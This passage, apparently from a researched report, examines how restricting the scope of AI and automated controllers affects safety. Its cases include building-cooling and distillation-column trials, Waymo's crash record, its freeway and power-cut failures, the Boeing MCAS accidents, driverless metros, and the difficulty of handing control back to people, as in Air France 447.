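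Each test lasted three months. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller alternated, usually daily, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept within the 24 measurement limits about as often as the rule-based controller. Both broke some limits, partly because the engineers had set certain ones too tightly.

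The researchers found it very hard to write the limits. A building manager could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but could not list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some limits on actions conflicted, leaving no permitted action. The team had to work with Trane to find out which limits the plant needed.

The researchers also found a fault that ordinary accuracy checks had missed. The rule-based controller had used the same settings for most of the historical data, so the AI's model learned to predict energy use without accounting for the effect of the AI's own actions. When the researchers changed one setting at a time, the predictions hardly moved. Running a plant within a narrow range of settings can therefore make a model trained on its data less reliable for control, even if it makes the plant safer to run in the meantime.

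Luo and colleagues narrowed the task too. They did not let the AI choose the order in which chillers started and stopped, because the effects of that order lasted for weeks, while most other actions had an effect within minutes or hours. They say they could not test how much each safeguard contributed, because every version would have needed a long run in varied weather. They also excluded the two hours after each change of controller from the analysis, which makes the energy comparison fairer but removes a period when unexpected behaviour might be more likely.

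*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) presents a reinforcement learning controller for the chilled-water valves that regulate cooling in hotel rooms and public areas. The controller has run on 104 units in shadow mode, calculating commands without sending them. Once active, it could move each valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes.

The first version trained on a simulation built from the hotel's records. In those records, hot rooms tended to have open valves because the existing controller opened the valves to cool them. For some units, the simulation reproduced that pattern instead of the cooling effect of opening a valve. Ali and colleagues replaced this version with one that learns from recorded actions and their results. After replaying 60 days of data, they concluded that the new version was fit to take control, but that only an active trial could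 show whether it did better than the existing controls.

Each stage of testing can establish different things about a controller. A simulation shows how it behaves in the simulation, replayed data show how its choices compare with past ones, and shadow mode shows what it would advise in current conditions. None of these shows how the building would respond if the controller acted for weeks. An interaction that begins only when the controller moves the valves cannot appear until the active trial.

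### A distillation column in production

The column at ENEOS Materials has the longest public record of direct control among these trials. Yokogawa (2022) describes the first continuous run, which lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, when the plant belonged to JSR. Before the run, operators adjusted the column's two valves by hand because conventional controllers could not balance its liquid level against the use of waste heat.

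According to Yokogawa, the AI controller works within 5% either side of the target level. Rule-based limits restricted its commands, the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and operators could switch it off. Before the run, the engineers used operating data to check what the AI would have done during past problems. Control Global reports that for six months the AI only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and entered themselves.

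Yokogawa announced that the controller needed "basically, no human intervention" during the run, but didn't mention the operators' phone calls about stopping the AI, which came out in a later interview. Counts of manual takeovers and substandard product would both be zero for this run, although the staff were unsure several times whether the controller was working properly.

The 40% cut in steam is relative to manual operation. Nobody has published a comparison with a version of the controller that controls more of the plant or has looser limits. ENEOS also chose a task that suited the method, with a clear goal and plenty of data, so the result may not carry over to the tasks that other plants most want to automate.

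Accounts of the software's history differ slightly. The new version started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown, but Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Both accounts can be true if they refer to different shutdowns. Whether the model was replaced matters because one version's trouble-free hours are weaker evidence about the next version than about itself.

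ENEOS staff are working on a new model to narrow the variation in the column's level from 5% to about 2%. If it doesn't work, they plan to return to the current model. This is a sensible precaution against faults that show up quickly, but it would not help with a fault that appears only in rare conditions, after staff have come to trust the new model.

### Which failures the studies could detect

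The studies differ in what they compared and in what they counted as a failure.

| Study | What differed | Was the rest the same? | Failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapia and colleagues | Range of actions | Mostly | None, only lost welfare |
| Marchesini and colleagues | When the controller may act | Yes, apart from training steps | Grid collapse, overloads |
| Zetto and colleagues | Number of actions | Yes | Grid collapse |
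| Malik | Whether a filter can veto actions | Unclear | Grid collapse, overloads |
| Luo and colleagues | AI or rule-based control | No, the method changed too | Breaches of 24 listed limits |
| Yokogawa's column | AI or manual control | No, the method changed too | Takeovers, substandard product |

Only the first four varied a controller's scope, all in simulation, and their results were mixed. Acting only under stress helped a great deal, limiting the size of each action made the RAND game stable but much less efficient, and removing too many actions made performance worse.

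None of the studies sorted its failures into anticipated and unanticipated ones. Many grid studies measure safety with a fixed list of violations. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), for example, uses

safety cost = 0.9 × share of steps with an overloaded line + 0.1 × share of steps with a voltage violation

A controller could score zero on this measure while causing a problem that its designers did not think to include. Survival time is a better measure in this respect, because a run ends when the grid collapses, whatever the cause. But the simulator can only produce collapses that its equations allow. A simulator without the data centres' rule for counting voltage dips could not have reproduced the loss of demand in Virginia in 2024.

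The simulations also had too few runs to show how restrictions affect rare failures. If half of runs with a wide controller fail and a quarter of runs with a narrow one do, about 55 runs of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same test needs about 47,000 runs of each. The RAND study used 50 runs per setting and Malik used 20 or 30. Those numbers are enough to detect large differences in common failures, but not to detect that a restriction halved the rate of rare ones. Simulated runs take few enough resources that researchers could do many more.

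Plants cannot produce evidence that quickly. After 840 hours without a dangerous failure, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than once every 280 hours, or about 12 days. The two commercial cooling tests total at most 2,200 hours under AI control, so the upper limit for any type of failure that did not occur would be about one a month.

Four years of continuous running at ENEOS would be about 35,000 hours. If no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the limit on the failure rate would fall to one every 16 months. That is a respectable record for one column, but engineers would need about eight times as many hours to show a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours. The calculation also depends on the controller and its operating conditions staying the same, and ENEOS plans to replace the model.

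## What the record in transport shows

Plant trials have been too short to reveal rare failures, but transport has much longer records of automation with a limited scope. Waymo runs driverless taxis in parts of certain cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Assuming an average speed of 15 miles per hour, that is about 18 million hours, or roughly 500 times as long as the AI controller at ENEOS has run.

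### Crash rates on surface streets

Waymo compares its crashes with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same counties. The comparison covers every road except freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. The table shows how many vehicles per million miles were in a crash that injured anyone.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
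|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected at the human rate. The company doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. That mileage is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but RAND assumed there would be no deaths.

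The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that US law requires, and other researchers can download the data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) set out the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the total was 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

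### How much the restrictions explain

Waymo's choice of roads probably explains little of the difference, because the human figures also exclude freeways and reflect the same neighbourhoods. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would be 74% lower. Even if the true human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes.

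Weather is harder to rule out. Waymo suspended service in six cities after storms in May 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026), while people could still drive and have crashes. If such pauses let Waymo avoid conditions that account for 5% of human injury crashes but very few miles, leaving those crashes out would lower the human rate from 3.77 to 3.58 and the difference from 82% to 81%. The pauses would explain the whole difference only if about four-fifths of human injury crashes happened in conditions that Waymo avoids.

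Newer cars account for a small part of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars, and 86% and 90% fewer than the latest human-driven cars. These figures imply that the latest human-driven cars had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall.

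The types of crash suggest that the cars also drive differently from people. On Waymo's figures, injury crashes involving a single vehicle fell by 97% and those between vehicles at intersections by 96%, but crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind fell by only 48%. A careful driver can avoid running off the road but cannot always avoid being hit from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which covers every company that files the federal reports but does not give crash rates, found a mix of crash types that also suggests this difference. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says public data are too limited for a comparison with sober drivers or with taxi drivers, and either group would probably be harder to beat.

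The crash rates reflect the combined performance of the cars and the remote staff from whom they can request information in confusing situations. Nobody has separated out the staff's contribution.

The figures also combine miles driven by many versions of the software. The same paper on insurance pricing gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so more than a third of the miles come from the following six months. Under the 3/n rule, a new version counts as a new system, but Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions.

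So restricting the cars explains only a modest part of the gap between them and human drivers on the same streets. This doesn't show whether the cars would do as well outside their limits, though Waymo's move onto freeways provides some evidence.

### Adding freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents. Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled nearly 3,900 cars to correct the software.

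The corrections did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

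Waymo says nobody was hurt in the recent incidents on Route 101, and it has not driven enough freeway miles for a useful crash rate. But its cars had driven more than 200 million miles by February 2026, and their excellent record on surface streets did not show how they would behave at a freeway closure. This is decent evidence that restricting the cars to surface streets had been preventing failures that could not be seen in the crash rates.

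An operating domain also works only if the controller or a person can tell when conditions fall outside it. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars blocked traffic in the city in November because they could not get through flooded streets. The company then paused service there. A rule against driving in floods helps only once a car, or someone watching the weather, recognises the flood.

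### The San Francisco power cut

A stationary car adds nothing to the crash rate unless somebody hits it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut stopped many of Waymo's cars at once:

1. A fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the area.
2. Waymo's cars treated each dark light as a four-way stop, as their designers intended, but some also asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go.
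3. So many cars asked at the same time that the staff fell behind.
4. Cars waited for an answer where they were, some of them in the middle of intersections.
5. The waiting cars added to traffic jams that the dark lights had already caused.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms this sequence and adds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The company was still serving passengers at 4 pm. According to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that a car was blocking a fire engine, and Waymo paused the service at 6 pm. The chief executive told the mayor at 8:24 pm that all the reported locations were clear.

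*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the local fleet at about 1,000 cars, so some must have stopped more than once, though some accounts give the number of stoppages as the number of cars. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to the county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA). One ambulance lost 40 minutes. Cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

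Asking staff for confirmation is a sensible rule for one car. If a single traffic light fails, a few cars ask, each waits briefly, and the staff may prevent a crash. Waymo introduced the rule when its fleet was small and says it worked in smaller power cuts. An engineer who tested one car at an intersection with a failed light would have had no reason to change the rule.

The trouble came from the shared staff. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people at a time assist the whole fleet, which then had more than 2,500 cars in several cities. Suppose 12 of them were free for San Francisco and each answer took a minute. If the cars sent ten requests a minute, most would get an answer quickly. At 16 requests a minute, the queue would grow by four cars a minute, so after half an hour 120 cars would be waiting and a car joining the queue would wait ten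 minutes.

The confirmation rule coupled otherwise independent cars through this queue. It also coupled them to the power grid, because one failed substation determined how many cars requested confirmation at once. Similarly, the data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid together after counting the same voltage dips. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if each request concerns only one car.

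Restricting the service to a few cities may have made the stoppage worse. Waymo had about 40% of its fleet in San Francisco, so one local failure could affect many cars. If the same cars had been spread across the country, the power cut would have affected only a few of them.

The loss of mobile service may also have contributed. CBS News reports that it cut the cars off from the company, but Waymo's account does not mention this. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed regulators for requiring a connection. The two causes are hard to weigh because Waymo declined to tell city officials how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has for each car.

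Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a power cut, so that cars cross dark intersections without asking remote staff. This removes the queue of requests, but a wrong alert could affect every car. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the safety researcher Missy Cummings proposed that regulators require backup remote operations. This would let staff handle more requests, but the cars would still depend on them.

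### A fleet stops in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that nobody was injured, although local media said some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours.

The police did not explain what had failed. According to *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. Some stopped on ring roads, and several drivers ran into the cars in front of them. This is a press account, not an official finding, but in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a professor at Tongji University also suspected a communication failure.

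If that account is right, the cars stopped for a different reason than in San Francisco, where many were waiting for people to respond. But both designs treated a stationary car as safe. That assumption is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but much less so for a hundred on a city's main roads.

China suspended new permits for driverless cars after the stoppage, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that approvals had resumed by late July. A draft national standard would require a car to respond sensibly on its own when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. The rule would loosen the coupling between cars and the cloud by giving each car more authority, whereas the usual advice is to narrow a controller's scope.

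### How MCAS grew

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was a flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. According to AirlineRatings, it was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was pointing too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

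MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the aircraft at a high angle to the oncoming air. Its task stayed the same during development, but Bellamy (2019) reports from the Indonesian accident investigation that Boeing extended the system to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser to 2.5 degrees.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. Both crashed shortly after take-off, when airliners normally fly far below cruising speed, so the extension to low speeds probably mattered.

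In each case one sensor reported the wrong angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, a repair shop had set the sensor incorrectly and nobody had noticed. The false reading made MCAS push the nose down. When the pilots corrected this with a switch and then released it, MCAS reset and pushed again five seconds later.

Each push moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees from wherever it already was. If the pilots undid 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 1 degree out of place after one push and 4 degrees out after four. The limit on each command therefore did not limit the total movement. After enough pushes, the crews could no longer raise the nose with the control column alone.

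Boeing's safety analysis rated an unintended MCAS movement as "major", a category that did not require a more rigorous study of how it could happen. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the analysis did not consider repeated false activations and assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots, together with the repeated activations, were inconsistent with the "major" rating.

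The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* traces part of the problem to how Boeing certified the aircraft. Because the company presented the MAX as a version of an existing model, it had reason to play down the effects of anything new. Its designers treated MCAS as "a discrete addition" and did not thoroughly examine how a fault would affect other systems or the pilots. An international panel that reviewed the certification warned that a process focused on the changed parts can miss effects on the whole aircraft and its crew.

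The US Federal Aviation Administration then spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the design. The table summarises the main changes it required (FAA, 2020).

| | Before the accidents | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A false reading from one could activate MCAS | MCAS uses both and guards against a faulty reading |
| Repetition | MCAS could push again after every correction | It pushes once each time the angle becomes too high |
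| Total movement | A fixed step, wherever the stabiliser was | It stops while the pilots can still control the nose |
| Faulty flight computer | In a very rare case, safety depended on a quick response from the pilots | A monitor detects and stops wrong commands |

The FAA found the computer fault only because it examined the wider stabiliser system, not just MCAS. The first three changes limit when and how far MCAS can act, but they don't change its task. An engineer who checked only whether MCAS still had one small task would have seen no difference between the first design, the version on the aircraft that crashed and the repaired version.

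The accidents are strong evidence that a narrow task does not make a controller safe, but weaker evidence about AI, because MCAS followed rules its programmers had written. A learned controller's scope could grow in the same way if its owner raised a limit or let it act in new conditions without repeating the analysis behind the original limits.

### Driverless metros

Lille, in northern France, has run metro trains without drivers since 1983, and cities including Vancouver, Copenhagen and Paris have followed. A metro controller has a much smaller task than the controller of a driverless car, because it only has to start the train, keep to a speed and stop at the next platform, without having to steer.

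The surroundings are simpler too. Trains run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, with no road crossings. One organisation usually controls the trains, the track and the signals. Many lines also have platform doors that open only when a train is there.

This changes what stopping does. A train that travels at speed v and brakes at a steady rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

A train travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared takes 200 metres to stop. The signalling system therefore keeps a longer stretch of track than this clear ahead of every train, so if one train stops without warning, the next one stops behind it. A power cut can strand passengers, sometimes for hours, but the stopped trains don't block ambulances, because ambulances don't use the track.

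Driverless metros have had few serious accidents in more than forty years, although those that happened are easier to list than to turn into a rate:

- In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at a terminus and hit the end of the track, injuring about 200 people.
- In Yokohama in 2019, a train left a terminus backwards and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, but the control system had registered the change. The lamp at Three Mile Island had the same flaw.
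- In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an empty train that a member of staff was driving by hand collided with an automatic one, injuring more than 200.

Fences and doors also protect people outside the trains. On lines without platform doors, passengers can fall or jump onto the track, and even a controller that has always obeyed signals may be unable to stop the train in time.

This record does not show that removing drivers made metros safer. Metros with drivers are also very safe, largely because they have the same separate tracks and similar signalling. A closer comparison is possible in Paris, which converted its oldest line to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012, but serious collisions were probably already so rare on that line that even a halving would take decades to detect.

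If metros are similarly safe with and without drivers, the protected track probably matters more than who or what drives the train. The track removes interactions for every train, whereas a limit on one controller leaves the interactions among its neighbours in place. Waymo's service area restricts where its cars go, but inside it they still share the road with ambulances, construction crews and each other.

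Protecting the surroundings costs money and reduces flexibility. Paris had to fit platform doors along the whole line before it could run driverless trains on it, and no city can fence off all its streets. Smaller changes can still remove a particular interaction. For example, batteries in San Francisco's traffic lights would have kept many of them working during the power cut, and driverless cars would not have needed to send queries about those lights.

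## What happens when control passes to people or backup systems

Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco when they faced decisions they could not make alone and had to wait for a person. Every restriction on a controller creates situations like this. If the flow into a distillation column leaves the AI controller's operating domain, or a filter has no safe command to send, an operator or a backup system must take over, often while something else is already going wrong.

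A narrower controller usually meets situations outside its scope more often, so it depends more on handing control safely to people or backup systems. Suppose a wide controller makes 10 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 hours and hands over control 100 times, while a narrower version makes 5 mistakes and hands over 2,000 times in the same period. If one handover in 1,000 goes wrong, the narrow controller leads to fewer total failures, about 7 compared with 10. If one in 100 goes wrong, it leads to more, 25 compared with 11.

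### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people with the hardest work and makes them worse at it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied process plants, noted that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. The rest includes stabilising the process when the automatic system can't. Meanwhile, operators lose the routine work that prepared them for this:

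- Manual skill fades. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, and may not know whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.
- Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people best remember what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have their skills.
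- Operators know less about the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An emergency allows no such preparation.

Watching a screen does not make up for this. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, its operators are poorly equipped to judge those decisions. The ENEOS operators had this difficulty when they phoned a colleague about the controller's strange valve movements.

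Bainbridge gave no accident rates, so her paper explains how handovers can fail but not how often they do. CISA similarly warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Some evidence comes from education. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes students who did better than their peers while practising with generative AI, but 17% worse in exams without it. They were learning a skill rather than maintaining one, so they most resemble operators who join a plant after the AI is already running it.

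### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover from it by lowering the nose.

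The timeline comes from BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The co-pilot on the right takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds, and later asks him several times to descend |
| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left display becomes correct again after 29 seconds |
| 2:10:51 | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The co-pilot on the right keeps raising the nose |
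| 2:11:37 | The co-pilot on the left takes control, and the other almost immediately takes it back without saying so |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| About 2:12:17 | The co-pilot on the right lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning starts again |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

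All three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The original fault had gone by then, but the crew's response to it had put the aircraft into a stall. The captain had less than three minutes to understand what had happened. The stall warning was misleading because it stopped while the stall was getting worse and returned when the pilot responded correctly.

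BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the appropriate procedure among the causes. The co-pilot on the right had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 18 take-offs, so he had probably spent most of that time in cruise, where the autopilot normally flies. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed readings, but BEA's records show that both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months.

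The accident closely matches Bainbridge's description, but it is one case. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and had flown on safely. The autopilot followed fixed rules. A learned controller could hand over control in the same way, and its operators might find it even harder to work out why it had stopped.

### How long people need to take over

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in partly automated cars, which ask the driver to take control when the automation reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles. One analysis of 520 cases found that drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to make their first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the average,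 so a car that allows just enough time for an average driver will give slower drivers too little.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), by the same researchers, tested 57 people in a driving simulator. Nine times, each person did a memory task while the car drove at 100 kilometres per hour, then had seven seconds to take over and avoid a collision ahead. In denser traffic, they braked harder and came closer to crashing. They performed best and felt most comfortable with about five or six seconds left after regaining control. Adding the average reaction time of 2.72 seconds gives about eight seconds, so a seven-second warning is slightly short even for an average driver.

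A much longer warning may not be better, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. The experiment also tested a fairly easy takeover, because the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started and the participants knew to expect one. The results do not show how people respond after hours of inactivity or years without practice.

### Operators with AI advice

Unlike a driver, who can look through the windscreen, a plant operator has to work out the situation from screens. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people on a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed the results of 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25. The first group had basic alarms and paper procedures. The second also had alarms sorted by importance, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth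 had all of these plus an AI that detected faults early and suggested what to do.

In the two simpler scenarios, which involved falling pressure in a tank, the group with AI advice reacted and recovered faster than the group with only sorted alarms and on-screen procedures. The AI made little difference in the hardest scenario, where participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while alarms flooded in. The advice did not significantly change the error rate in any scenario. However, with 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large change, such as a fall from 50% to 10%.

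Sorting the alarms significantly reduced errors in the hardest scenario (p = 0.034). This is only moderate evidence, because the researchers made many comparisons and some would look significant by chance. Still, improving the alarms might help operators in an emergency more than adding an adviser would.

People also make mistakes without AI. In *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), participants made 22 errors in 518 tasks, a rate of 4.25%, sometimes because they confused displays with nearly identical labels. If each step of a ten-step recovery independently had that error rate, the chance of at least one error would be about 35%. Operators can correct many errors before they matter, but only if they have time.

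The faults in the formaldehyde experiment were in the plant, not in the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of wrong AI advice in pathology. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In 29, correct advice led them to fix a wrong one. Experts under time pressure didn't follow wrong advice more often, but their estimates were further off when they followed it.

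The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work. Professional operators may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of overreliance, or none, in studies where experts did realistic versions of their own work.

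There is little comparable evidence from power grids. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to measure operators' performance, trust and mental workload, but reports a trial with only one person. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI recommendation tools in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves the decision to them. Choosing between plans may encourage operators to think about them, whereas a single recommendation is easy to approve without thinking.

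### When events are too fast

A person can help only if there is enough time to notice a problem, understand it, act and let the process respond. The events below allowed very different amounts of time.

| Event | Time available | What could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a power line | About 0.1 seconds | A relay |
| Spain, 2025, from the first large loss of generation to separation from France | 24 seconds | Automatic schemes |
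| Air France 447, from disconnection to the continuous stall warning | 46 seconds | A crew with a well-practised response |
| Water tank with a stuck inlet valve | 10 minutes | An operator with a working alarm |
| Ohio, 2003, from the first main line failure near Cleveland to the Sammis-Star trip | 61 minutes | A control room with working alarms |

Bainbridge drew similar boundaries. If a process can run for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is reasonable. If there is less time, operators may be able to gain some by using responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable enough, she thought they should not build a plant whose failure would have unacceptable consequences.

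Checking an AI's output also takes time. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes a face recognition system used by police in South Wales that produced 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches at 15 events. Staff who can check each match carefully might catch the false alarms, but an officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to check. Requiring human approval would therefore protect people in the first situation but do little in the second.

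Keeping a person in the loop works best for slow decisions, when the operator has evidence that does not come from the AI and regularly does the same task by hand. People are also valuable when no procedure fits. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers treat variation in human performance as a weakness, although training, procedures and automation all depend on people's ability to adapt.

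### New failures from monitors and backups

A backup system can respond faster than a person, but it adds parts that can fail or interact. One danger is a false trip, in which a safety device stops a healthy process. A false trip at a chemical plant may stop production for only a day, but restarting the plant brings its own hazards. When a false trip suddenly disconnects a large power plant, it disturbs the rest of the grid.

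Automatic control can also hide a fault until it is serious. Suppose a water tank develops a leak that grows slowly. The inlet valve starts at 50% open, and the controller opens it by one percentage point a day to keep the level at 2 metres. After 50 days the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall, and the operator takes over a leaking tank with no spare supply. An alarm on the valve's position would have revealed the leak weeks earlier. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and recommended this kind of monitoring.

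Backup systems are idle most of the time, so they can have hidden faults. At Three Mile Island, for example, shut valves blocked the water from the backup pumps.

A shared cause can disable several devices at once. Air France 447 had more than one speed probe, but ice affected them at the same time. An AI controller and its fallback might share a sensor, a power supply or a maintenance team that makes the same mistake on both.

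Finally, it may be unclear who is in charge. For part of Air France 447's descent, both co-pilots were moving their control sticks at once. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. An air traffic controller had instructed one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system signalled a climb, and they followed the controller. The other crew's system signalled a descent, which they followed, so both aircraft descended. Either safeguard could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Aviation authorities later clarified that crews should follow the collision-avoidance system when it conflicts with the controller. A plant needs an equally clear rule for which one a valve follows when the AI, its fallback and an operator give conflicting commands.

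### The dispute over redundancy

Perrow and Scott Sagan argued that adding safety devices can make a system more dangerous. One of Perrow's examples was the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. In 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added as a safety measure came loose there and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

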